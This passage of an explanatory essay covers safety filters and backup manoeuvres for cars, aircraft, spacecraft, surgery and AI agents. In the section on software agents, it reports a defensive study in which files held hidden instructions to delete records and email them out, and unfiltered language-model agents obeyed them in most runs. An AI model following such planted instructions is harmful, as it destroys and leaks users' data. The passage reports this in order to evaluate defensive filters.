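The computer therefore has to predict only a few seconds of movement to obtain a guarantee with no time limit. The guarantee is permanent because of S, which the method assumes and cannot create. If T is zero, R is no larger than S, and a longer T usually makes R larger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) explicitly assumes "privileged access" to a backup controller and a set in which that controller can hold the system. Hobbs and colleagues call such sets "seeds" of safety and say that engineers commonly find them using their knowledge of the particular machine.

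Three of the four conditions correspond to parts of this mathematics. S must be known in advance and lasting, and S can be reached from every state in R. The fourth condition, safety for others, depends on how the designer defines A. If the only rule is that a car must not hit anything, a car blocking an ambulance is in an allowed state.

### A braking car and a circling aircraft

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), its brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, and they then slow it by 6 m/s every second. It covers 15 m during the delay and 75 m while braking, so it needs 90 m. For a speed v, delay d and deceleration a, the formula is:

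stopping distance = v × d + v² / (2a)

R contains every state in which the car has at least this much clear road. At 15 m/s the car needs only about 26 m, because the braking part of the distance depends on the square of the speed.

The car takes 5.5 seconds to stop. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* that a prediction of braking has to cover more than the stopping time. Suppose the computer predicts only three seconds ahead, and the car is 80 m from the wall. After three seconds of braking, the car would have travelled 71 m and would still be moving at 15 m/s. The computer would predict no collision, but the car would hit the wall. Requiring the prediction to end in S prevents this mistake. But if the computer still predicted only three seconds ahead, it would then have to keep the car below 15 m/s, even on an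 empty road.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can fly in a circle. For a level turn at speed v and bank angle φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the radius is:

radius = v² / (g × tan φ)

An aircraft flying at 60 m/s with a bank of 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 640 m. This circle is the aircraft's terminal set. The aircraft repeats it every 67 seconds and needs a clear space nearly 1.3 km across.

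This guarantee holds only while the fuel lasts, and an hour's fuel is enough for about 54 laps. If the engineer includes fuel in the state, the circle is no longer invariant, because each lap ends with slightly less fuel than the last. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a spacecraft that can drift around another on a closed path with its thrusters off, which in their model uses no fuel.

### Checking before each step

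A safety filter is a program that sits between a machine and its ordinary controller, which may be a person, an autopilot or an AI model. Kim and colleagues compare three kinds of filter that use a backup manoeuvre.

Model predictive shielding works in a loop:

1. The ordinary controller proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action for one short interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre.
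3. If the simulated path stays in A and ends in S, the filter lets the action through.
4. Otherwise it starts the backup manoeuvre.

Suppose the filter checks the car every 0.1 seconds. At 30 m/s the car travels 3 m between checks and needs 90 m to stop, so the filter lets it continue at that speed only if at least 93 m of road is clear. If there is less, the car brakes immediately, and it still has 90 m because of the previous check. There is no previous check at the start, so the car must start in R.

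A filter called gatekeeper runs the same simulation for several switching times. It might first try ten more seconds of ordinary driving followed by the backup manoeuvre, then nine seconds, and so on. It accepts the longest period that works and starts the backup manoeuvre only if none does.

Backup control barrier functions correct commands gradually instead of switching to the backup manoeuvre. The filter calculates a margin h, the smallest gap between the predicted backup path and danger, and limits how fast that gap may shrink. If the limit is half the gap per second, a 20 m gap can shrink at up to 10 m/s, but a 2 m gap at only 1 m/s. Among the commands that satisfy the limit, the filter chooses the one closest to the ordinary controller's command. A driver would feel the car resist more and more, rather than brake suddenly.

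In theory, the limit must hold at every instant of the predicted path, which creates infinitely many constraints. Computers check only a sample of instants, so a violation could occur between two of them. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies when a finite number of constraints is enough. A wider margin can also account for the unchecked instants.

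### Why these filters intervene too often

The filters check whether the backup manoeuvre would work, so they may interrupt the ordinary controller when there is no danger. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot travelling along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a pocket in the side wall. In a second simulation, a car was driving in a clear lane, but its backup manoeuvre was to move to a lane farther across the road, and another vehicle was in between.

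| Filter | Hallway: steps left to the ordinary controller | Reached the goal? | Highway: steps left to the ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never completed its task. With gatekeeper, it retreated there once and then left, because the filter found that a later retreat, or arrival at the goal, would also be safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

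This freedom depends on predicting the ordinary controller's behaviour further ahead. Model predictive shielding relies on predicting only the next fraction of a second, whereas gatekeeper may rely on predicting several seconds. That is reasonable for a simple program that steers along a line, but less so for a human driver or a language model. The guarantee is lost if the controller does something unexpected while the backup manoeuvre would not yet work.

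A weak backup manoeuvre also makes a filter overcautious. If the car's backup manoeuvre brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 165 m to stop, so the filter intervenes 75 m earlier than it would with harder braking.

Some filters search for a safe path by trying random sequences of commands, so they may fail to find one even when it exists. Park and colleagues put a limit on the probability of this error. For instance, if 5% of the sequences the filter draws from were safe, 100 independent tries would all miss only about 0.6% of the time.

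Filters that work from camera images can also fail to distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues studied robots that compress each image into a short list of numbers, which may leave out an obstacle's position. They grouped recorded actions that looked alike to the filter. If 30 out of 100 safe actions fall into groups that also contain a dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse those 30 to block every dangerous action. In their navigation test, the filter that refused the fewest safe actions used a separate image processor trained only to recognise danger.

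### Flight tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test described here. The researchers tried a filter called Guardrails on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter used to test experimental flight software. They completed fourteen test scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

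Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the command for the backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup command's share λ equals e^(−βh), where h is the margin along the predicted backup path and β sets how sharply the filter reacts. If β is 1, the share is 5% when h is 3, about 50% when h is 0.7, and 100% when h reaches zero. Mixing the commands takes less computation than the usual barrier method, which has to calculate how small changes in the aircraft's state would change the whole predicted path.

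The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. It took the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its height, so it also suited height limits. The terminal set contained the states in which the aircraft had completed the turn.

In the height test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between those heights, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a forbidden area while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the area's edge. The longest test described lasted ten minutes and combined the boundary with a minimum height and a limit on g-force. The pilot tried several times to break the limits, and the aircraft never crossed the boundary or went below the minimum height.

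The g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the g-force it commanded on the assumption that the aircraft would respond in a simple, smooth way, but the real response was more complicated and overshot. Guardrails also began to act quite far above the minimum height. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limits, but they chose not to.

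The filter modelled the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and did not control airspeed, which fell rapidly in some tests. The height and boundary limits were imaginary, and the minimum height was more than 5 km up, so the aircraft could have crossed a limit without hitting anything. The tests are good evidence that the method can withstand a determined pilot, but they do not show how much margin it would need above real ground. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops such filters.

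### When the guarantee fails

The theorem applies to a model, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the filter is designed for a car that brakes at 6 m/s², but on a wet road the car brakes at only 4 m/s². If the car starts to brake 90 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

One remedy is to allow for a range of behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that estimate every state the system might reach under a bounded disturbance, and require all of them to end up in S. A filter that allows for any deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s² needs 127.5 m of clear road instead of 90 m, so it intervenes earlier on dry roads. It would still fail on ice that reduces deceleration below 4 m/s². Increasing T can enlarge R, but longer predictions also tend to be less accurate.

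If S is empty, R is empty too, so every check fails and the filter has no safe manoeuvre to switch to. A two-legged robot carrying a heavy box on a narrow staircase may be in this position. The engineer can then either guarantee safety only for a limited time, as with the circling aircraft, or change the machine or its surroundings so that a safe state exists.

The system may also be outside R already. If someone steps into the road 40 m ahead of the car, braking cannot prevent a collision, although it cuts the speed at impact from 30 to about 24 m/s and the energy by a third. The theorem does not apply to such states, and the backup manoeuvre may not be the least harmful response. A state outside R may still be safe if a different manoeuvre works, such as swerving. For example, an airliner on its take-off run passes a decision speed after which it may be unable to stop on the runway, but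 it can normally still take off.

### Why software tasks are harder

A few numbers are enough to predict the car's braking, because the physics is simple. No comparable model exists yet for the open-ended work of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that most protective software for agents only blocks suspicious actions, and that doing nothing can be dangerous. An agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle causes a crash. They trained a filter that uses text descriptions of the situation to recognise states from which an agent could still avoid failure, and to suggest a safer action. It worked better than blocking alone in simulated driving and online shopping. But each task needed a numerical definition of failure, such as a bank balance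 below the user's monthly living costs. The filter's safe region is also an estimate learned from training, so it lacks the guarantee that a known terminal set would provide.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate a guarantee for a small simulated file system. They reduce its state to four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it has received confirmation. Their filter uses records of past work to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each new state. It treats an action with too few records as maximally uncertain, and blocks that action if it could lead to harm.

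The tests of the filter used a scripted agent and several versions of a language model. In about 30% of runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important records and email them out. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With the filter, no agent caused harm in any of 1,050 runs, which puts the average rate of harm below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

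The guarantee depends on assumptions that are easier to meet in a small test than in an office. The chosen facts must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei detected the problem when they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, but they stress that passing such a test does not prove that the chosen facts are complete. The engineer must also list every possible result of every action, and one omission breaks the guarantee. No such list exists for an agent that can write new programs or send messages to strangers, because the results depend partly on what other people and programs do.

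The filter also has a halt command, which hands control to a person. Baheri and Wei assume that halting always leads to a permanent safe state unless harm has already occurred. This is true by design in their file system, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave both the old and the new copy incomplete, unless it can undo its work. The halt command has the same role as the parked car in the braking example, but customers and other programs may keep using the half-moved records after the agent halts.

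## What protects an aircraft or spacecraft that cannot stop midway?

For roughly the first half-minute of a take-off, an airliner's crew can brake to a stop on the runway. After that, the nearest safe place to stop is often the same runway, and flying back to it takes ten minutes or more. A spacecraft on its way to Saturn has nowhere to stop, but it can coast for weeks with most of its equipment off, except when it has to fire its engine at a particular time.

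### The last chance to brake

Before each take-off the crew work out a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature. V1 is the highest speed at which they can start braking and still stop before the runway ends. It must also be high enough that, if an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches it, the aircraft can still take off on the remaining power. Airlines therefore train crews to stop for a serious fault below V1 and to keep going above it.

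Suppose V1 is 75 m/s (270 km/h), full braking slows the aircraft by 3 m/s every second, and the crew have just enough runway left to stop, about 940 m. If they hesitate for two seconds while the aircraft is gaining 2 m/s every second, they begin braking at 79 m/s and 154 m farther along, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at about 140 km/h.

In the 1990s the FAA and the industry produced training material based on 74 cases in which an airliner ran off the runway after the crew abandoned take-off. In more than half of them, the crew started to brake above V1.

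Designers therefore suppress some warnings during take-off. On many Boeing airliners the fire bell stays silent from about V1 until the aircraft has climbed a few hundred feet, and Airbus aircraft suppress many warnings from 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet. A bell at that moment, even for a real fire, could prompt a pilot to brake when continuing the take-off is safer.

The rule against stopping a takeoff after V1 assumes that the aircraft can fly. In March 2017 the captain of an Ameristar MD-83 in Michigan pulled back on the controls after V1 and the nose did not rise, because wind had damaged the tail while the aircraft was parked. He braked and ran off the end of the runway. All 116 people survived, and the US investigators endorsed his decision.

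### Engines that shut down only on the ground

An engine stuck at high power can push an aircraft off the runway, as happened to a Saudi Arabian Airlines Boeing 737 in 1997 after the crew abandoned a take-off. According to a document on the Boeing 787, copied into the pilots' forum thread that includes AAKEE's *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing* (2025), regulators had accepted that crews would recognise a runaway engine and shut it down by hand, but studies after the accident showed that on some aircraft they might not manage it.

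The 787 therefore has automatic equipment that cuts the fuel to a runaway engine. According to a technical description that oldmacdonald757 (2025) posted in the same forum thread, the equipment acts when the aircraft is on the ground, the pilot has set the thrust lever to idle, and the engine is running above idle and not slowing down. The ground condition keeps a false trip from shutting down an engine in flight.

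The restriction leaves a gap just before touchdown. Boeing found that a runaway engine combined with a strong crosswind might make the 787 uncontrollable on or very near the ground. The company asked for an exemption from the rule that no single failure may endanger the aircraft, according to the FAA's *Petition For Exemption* (2016).

The low probability of an accident helps explain why Boeing considered the risk acceptable. The forum document puts runaway thrust at about one event per 10 million flight hours for aircraft then in service, which is 100 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure. If such a failure could destroy the aircraft only during ten seconds of a two-hour flight, the risk would fall to about 0.14 in a billion per hour, well inside the limit, and the rarity of strong crosswinds would lower it further. Boeing still needed an exemption because the single-failure rule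 applies however unlikely the failure is.

On 17 January 2019, an All Nippon Airways (ANA) 787 with 118 people on board landed at Osaka, and both its engines shut down after the crew selected reverse thrust. The aircraft rolled about 8,000 feet and stopped on the runway. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* reports that technical staff spent 40 minutes trying to help the crew restart the engines before a tug pulled the aircraft to the gate. Aviation Week's *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown* reports that the airline found nothing wrong with the engines. ANA attributed the shutdown to the aircraft's thrust protection. AVweb also mentions, second-hand, a Boeing bulletin warning that selecting reverse thrust too soon after touchdown can trigger the protection.

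The official evidence is better for an Air Baltic Airbus A220 that lost both engines as it touched down in Copenhagen in July 2021. TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation A21F0092* (2021), from Canada's accident investigators, says the trouble began as the aircraft started its descent. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2022) explains the fault in the software. The automatic throttle had just increased power to hold the aircraft's speed when the pilot pulled the levers back to idle. For a moment the engines produced more thrust than the pilot had commanded, and the software recorded a malfunction.

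The restriction on in-flight shutdown kept both engines running as commanded and prevented a disaster in the air. But the software had no way to clear the fault it had recorded after a brief disagreement, so it shut the engines down as soon as the wheels carried the aircraft's weight, long after the disagreement had ended. The mistake affected both engines because they ran the same software and received the same throttle movement.

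Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft rolled clear of the runway. The FAA still warned that losing engine and hydraulic power could weaken the brakes and send an aircraft off the runway. It required airlines to install revised software that is harder to trigger by mistake and can clear the fault in flight. The work cost about $170 per engine.

Reverse thrust is also useful only on the ground. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. AIN's *FAA Advisory Circular Addresses Unwanted Reverse Thrust* (2024) describes new guidance for manufacturers on preventing this.

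### Continued safe flight and landing

Regulators require aircraft to be capable of "continued safe flight and landing" after a failure in flight. This means the pilots can keep control and land at a suitable airport without exceptional skill or strength. The flight may still last hours after the failure, so people can disagree about whether the aircraft is safe enough to continue.

In February 2005, one of the four engines on a British Airways Boeing 747 failed just after take-off from Los Angeles. The crew shut it down and flew on towards London, but landed in Manchester. The FAA proposed a penalty because it considered the aircraft unairworthy, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2006). British investigators judged that the aircraft had been in a safe condition to continue, and found that airlines had different policies on continuing a flight after an engine failure. The aircraft could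 fly on three engines, and the dispute was about how much safety margin it should keep over an ocean.

Regulators can also keep an aircraft with reduced protection on the ground. In October 2019, worn solder joints in the electronic control of a General Electric GE90 engine caused an uncontrolled increase to high thrust. The FAA responded by forbidding departures when certain warning messages about the engine controls appear, so a false warning delays passengers at the gate.

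In flight, equipment can reduce its functions in steps, hand control to the pilots, or automatically return the aircraft to a safe path.

### Giving up functions in steps

The flight-control computers on most Airbus airliners normally stop the pilot from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift. If sensors or computers fail, some of these limits disappear. After further failures, the sidestick moves the control surfaces more directly, without computed limits. The aircraft becomes harder to fly at each step but remains controllable.

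On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst after take-off from Singapore, and fragments damaged many other systems. The aircraft lost some of its flight-control protection, and the crew spent nearly an hour working through warning messages. They landed with all 469 people unhurt.

After a fault, an engine controller can keep the last known valid setting, much as US rules require a ship to hold its speed and thrust after a control failure. This happened on an Eclipse 500, a small twin-engine jet, near Chicago in June 2008. The pilot had pushed the thrust levers hard forward, which caused a fault. AOPA's *Emergency landing leads to Eclipse AD* explains that the controls then defaulted, as designed, to the last known setting, which was full thrust on both engines.

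Full thrust helps an aircraft escape sinking air but is bad for landing. The pilot shut down one engine, and the other then dropped to idle and no longer responded to its lever. He landed without injuries.

Vern Raburn, the head of Eclipse, explained the interaction in AIN's *Emergency AD Targets Eclipse Thrust Levers* (2008). Shutting down the first engine cleared its control fault, so the computer treated that engine as healthy and used its idle setting for the one still running. Raburn admitted that neither the company nor the FAA had anticipated a double fault or prepared an adequate procedure for it. A setting that is safe in one phase of flight had stayed active in the next, and the pilot had to work out how to recover by himself.

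### Handing control to the pilots

Many automatic systems switch off when their measurements become unreliable. Disconnecting keeps an autopilot from steering with bad data, but the pilots have to take over just when their own information is least reliable.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The captain was on his rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

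The aircraft was still flying well. If the pilots had kept its nose slightly raised and its thrust roughly constant, it would have continued to fly while the ice cleared, and the speed readings recovered within a minute. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

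Warning suppression then made recovery harder. The stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, but when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced it. When the pilot briefly and correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. Suppressing doubtful data would normally prevent false warnings, but here it kept the warning silent during the wrong action.

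Other crews had survived similar losses of speed data, so handing control to the pilots could work. But the pilots had to recognise the problem, remember the right pitch and thrust, and avoid unnecessary control inputs while the sensors recovered. French investigators found weaknesses in training for this situation at high altitude.

People are a poor fallback if they have to respond at once. If an aircraft can remain stable for several minutes after its automation disconnects, the crew have time to work out what has happened. The handover would then come closer to meeting one condition for a safe state, which is that it lasts until help arrives, in this case from the pilots. Flight 447 could have flown on for minutes with very little correction, but the crew had no clear indication of that.

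### A protective action on bad data

Equipment that acts by itself avoids the delay of a handover, but it can also move the aircraft when it triggers by mistake. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when a faulty unit began sending spikes of wrong data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, while two other units sent correct data. The flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

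To reject isolated spikes, the computers used the last valid reading for 1.2 seconds whenever one value differed too much from the others. But if another spike arrived just as this period ended, the computers could accept it as valid. Australian investigators found only this one case of the failure causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, but even a rare false trip can cause serious harm when the protective action is violent. Airbus changed the method.

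Boeing's 737 MAX had a much weaker defence against bad data. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high, but it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and this cycle repeated many times until they lost control.

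A different sensor failure set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement of the tail and stop it with cockpit switches, so this protection also relied on pilots taking over with little warning.

The revised MCAS software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is safe because the aircraft can fly without it.

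A false trip by MCAS pushed a normally flying aircraft's nose down towards the ground. The threshold formula therefore required strong evidence before the software acted. The original design let it act on a reading from one sensor, as if acting always led to a safe state.

### Pulling up before the ground

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters seems to be a counterexample to the claim that protection without a safe state needs so much evidence. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The aircraft is then flying away from the ground at several hundred kilometres an hour, so it still has to be flown. The system entered service in 2014 and by 2021 had saved at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots.

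The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to enter a safety margin above the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at about 1,200 km/h. The system recovered the aircraft, and the pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up.

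A simple calculation shows how short the manoeuvre is. Suppose the aircraft is already upright and diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s. After allowing for gravity, a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards:

radius = v² / (4g) = 250² / 39.2 ≈ 1,590 m

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 m

The recovery takes about five seconds, or longer if the aircraft has to roll first. Either way, the computer has to predict only a short stretch of flight, using physics that engineers have tested thoroughly.

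Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose, so they would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary manoeuvres. The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. In tests, pilots tended to regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses another 265 m of height in 1.5 seconds, so the designers had to give up some safety margin to make the system acceptable to pilots.

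The system can act without a safe state because doing nothing is almost certain to be worse. If a crash is the only harm that matters, the system should act when doing so makes a crash less likely. In the last two seconds of a dive with an unconscious pilot, a crash is almost certain if the system does nothing, so a recovery that failed one time in 20 would still be far better than waiting. When MCAS acted on a bad sensor, the risk of doing nothing was only the tiny risk of an ordinary flight, and the action raised it enormously.

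This is the strongest objection to making a safe state a condition for all automatic protection. A known, reachable state that is better than doing nothing can be enough, provided the equipment can tell that doing nothing would be disastrous. With a safe state, q₁ is close to zero even if the alarm is false, so the equipment needs to know very little about q₀. Ground-collision avoidance, by contrast, needs an accurate position, a good terrain map and a reliable prediction of the pull-up.

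Its errors are also less dangerous than those of MCAS. If the terrain map shows a hill that does not exist, the aircraft climbs away from the ground, and the pilot usually has plenty of clear air to take over. A false pull-up could still be dangerous if another aircraft is flying close above in formation. The guarantee tested on the VISTA aircraft depended on a manoeuvre the aircraft could repeat or hold, whereas this system only has to give the pilot another chance to take control. If the pilot remains unconscious, the system can pull the aircraft up again but cannot land it.

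### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland can bring a small aircraft to a safe state on the ground when its pilot can no longer fly. It starts when someone presses a button or when the aircraft detects certain emergencies. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020.

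Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. Low pressure can make people confused before they notice anything wrong. Autoland engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

The radio announcement reported an incapacitated pilot, but according to the operator both pilots were fully conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They decided to leave Autoland in control because they faced mountains, cloud, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure, and they could not use only part of the system. They monitored it and could have taken over.

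The trigger did not have to detect whether the pilots were awake, because landing was a sensible response to the loss of pressure either way. A mistaken diagnosis therefore did little harm. Other aircraft had to keep clear and the airport had to close the runway for a while, but these disruptions are minor compared with the danger of an aircraft that nobody is flying.

A single landing shows that an automatic response can last many minutes and still end in an ordinary safe state, but it cannot establish how often the system would succeed. Autoland also depends on far more equipment than an engine cut-off does, since it needs working engines, controls, navigation and brakes for the whole approach. Designers have to prepare for everything that could interrupt the flight before it is complete.

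### Safe mode in space

Most interplanetary spacecraft can wait much longer than an aircraft. In safe mode, a craft stops its observations, switches off non-essential equipment, turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature and power within limits, and listens for instructions. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design practice from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), requires this state to last at least two weeks. If priorities conflict, the craft has to protect its hardware first, then its ability to receive commands, then its ability to send data.

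When a craft cannot stop midway, a false alarm must not put it or its mission at risk. The Cassini mission to Saturn shows why engineers wanted that rule. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) lists the six times Cassini had gone into safe mode by then.

| Date | What caused it |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | A backup star sensor did not line up with the main one |
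| January 1999 | A limit in the pointing software was too sensitive |
| May 2001 | Operators left a setting out of a command sequence |
| May 2003 | Operators left out a pointing instruction |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray switched off a radio amplifier |
| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command |

None of these events was a lasting breakdown of the spacecraft. Each cost the engineers time and sometimes observations, but Cassini survived them all.

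Operators send help by radio, so a spacecraft that stops receiving their commands needs a way to restore contact on its own. Cassini had a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived. If several days passed without one, the spacecraft responded as if its receiver or pointing had failed. It entered safe mode, waited 15 hours for a command, and then switched to spare radio parts one group at a time, with pauses of five to seven hours. After almost six days, it switched computers and repeated the procedure until a command got through.

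The two-week limit became less useful once Cassini was orbiting Saturn. The craft needed three small course corrections on each orbit, and missing them could send it off its planned route. Safe mode still protected the craft, but staying in it too long could now harm the rest of the mission. Engineers had added a response that switched to the main antenna after an hour, raising Cassini's data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits a second. A million bits of diagnostic data would then take about nine minutes to send instead of more than two days.

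Practice also shortened recovery. Barber (2007) writes in *Safing* that Cassini's team had rehearsed the 2007 fault a year earlier, and that preparing the strategy had taken five days of meetings. When the fault occurred, just after a close pass of the moon Iapetus, engineers diagnosed it within an hour of regaining the signal and recovered nearly all the observations. A safe state needs to last long enough for people to reach the craft and understand the problem.

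### Burns that must not stop

Safe mode works because a coasting spacecraft usually loses little by waiting. But a craft arriving at a planet has to slow down at the right time, or it flies past. For a critical event such as entering orbit, JPL reverses its normal order of priorities. NASA's practice requires the craft to complete the event "with spacecraft safety having lower priority" until it is over.

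When Cassini reached Saturn on 30 June 2004, it had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit. A scientist in PBS's *Triumph at Saturn Part II* described the alternative as "a billion dollar fly by". Radio signals took 83 minutes each way, so engineers could not have learned of a problem and sent a correction before the burn was due to end. Recovering from safe mode would have taken at least 48 hours, but *Cassini mission hinges on Wednesday's engine firing* (Harwood, 2004) reports that Cassini had only about seven hours to complete the burn.

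For the burn that would put Cassini into orbit, engineers switched off unneeded fault monitors to make a false trip less likely. The radio and main computer could both fail without affecting the burn, because a separate computer controlled the craft's direction and engine. The engineers left the pointing and thrust monitors on, since a burn in the wrong direction would not put Cassini into orbit.

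If one of those monitors had detected a fault, the response would have worked as follows:

1. The computer stops the engine and tries to correct the fault.
2. It returns to the last marked point in its instructions at which everything was in order.
3. It sends again the commands needed to prepare the craft.
4. It restarts the burn on the second engine, about ten minutes after the first one stopped.

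Harwood quotes the lead engineer, Julie Webster, calling this "mark and rollback". The ten-minute delay depended on having a spare engine, since the first would have needed at least two hours to cool. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that in ordinary operation, a sequence the computer cancels does not restart by itself. A critical sequence instead waits for the fault response to finish and then continues.

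JPL also requires stronger evidence before equipment cancels a critical sequence. If one faulty sensor could trigger the cancellation, the system must wait until independent detections agree at the same time. The threshold is higher because a false trip does much more harm during the burn. NASA's practice normally requires false alarms to be harmless, but treats this as a goal during critical events. Cassini's first engine completed the burn, so the restart procedure was never needed.

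A false trip delayed the NEAR Shoemaker spacecraft's entry into orbit around the asteroid Eros by more than a year. In December 1998, the craft started a long burn to match its speed with the asteroid. The normal jolt as the engine started exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, and the computer stopped the burn within seconds. The craft then used 29 kg of fuel trying to control its direction, and operators lost contact for about 27 hours. NEAR flew past Eros and had to go around the Sun before it could enter orbit in February 2000.

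When Japan's Akatsuki probe reached Venus in December 2010, its main engine was supposed to burn for 12 minutes. A blocked valve reduced the flow of fuel, the engine burned abnormally, and the craft began to turn away from its planned direction. The computer stopped the burn after 158 seconds and put Akatsuki into safe mode. The craft survived but passed Venus and went into orbit around the Sun.

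Akatsuki took five years to return to Venus. Its main engine was too damaged to use, so in December 2015 the Japanese space agency spent about 20 minutes firing the small thrusters that normally control the craft's direction. This put Akatsuki into orbit, but each circuit took more than ten days instead of the planned 30 hours, so it made close observations far less often. By the time it arrived, it had outlived its design life of four and a half years, and two of its cameras stopped working a year later.

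Akatsuki's first attempt might still have failed if the spacecraft had been ordered to keep burning. Its engine was failing and pointing in the wrong direction, and it had no second main engine. Continuing might have destroyed the craft, and stopping saved enough fuel for the attempt that succeeded. JPL's rule is most useful when the spacecraft can finish the critical event despite the fault, as Cassini could with its spare engine and seven-hour window.

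## What happens when a medical machine stops during treatment?

A surgical operation, like Cassini's engine burn, has phases that the team must finish once it starts them. The team can cancel before the first incision and lose only a morning, but once a surgeon has cut into a large blood vessel, the patient could bleed to death within minutes if the team stopped.

### Few places to pause

General anaesthesia often includes a drug that paralyses the muscles, so the patient needs a ventilator to breathe. If the ventilator fails, the anaesthetist squeezes a bag to push air into the patient's lungs. Turning off the anaesthetic is not safe either, because the patient would start to wake up with an open wound.

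Stopping a machine can be even more dangerous during heart surgery. A heart-lung machine takes blood from the veins, adds oxygen and pumps it into the aorta, the body's main artery, at four or five litres a minute. The surgeon then clamps the aorta and stops the heart with a potassium-rich solution. If the pump fails, the heart cannot take over until the surgeon has closed it, removed the clamp and got it beating again. At normal body temperature, the brain can suffer lasting damage after about five minutes without blood. Heart-lung machines are therefore fail-operational, with backup batteries and a hand crank for the pump.

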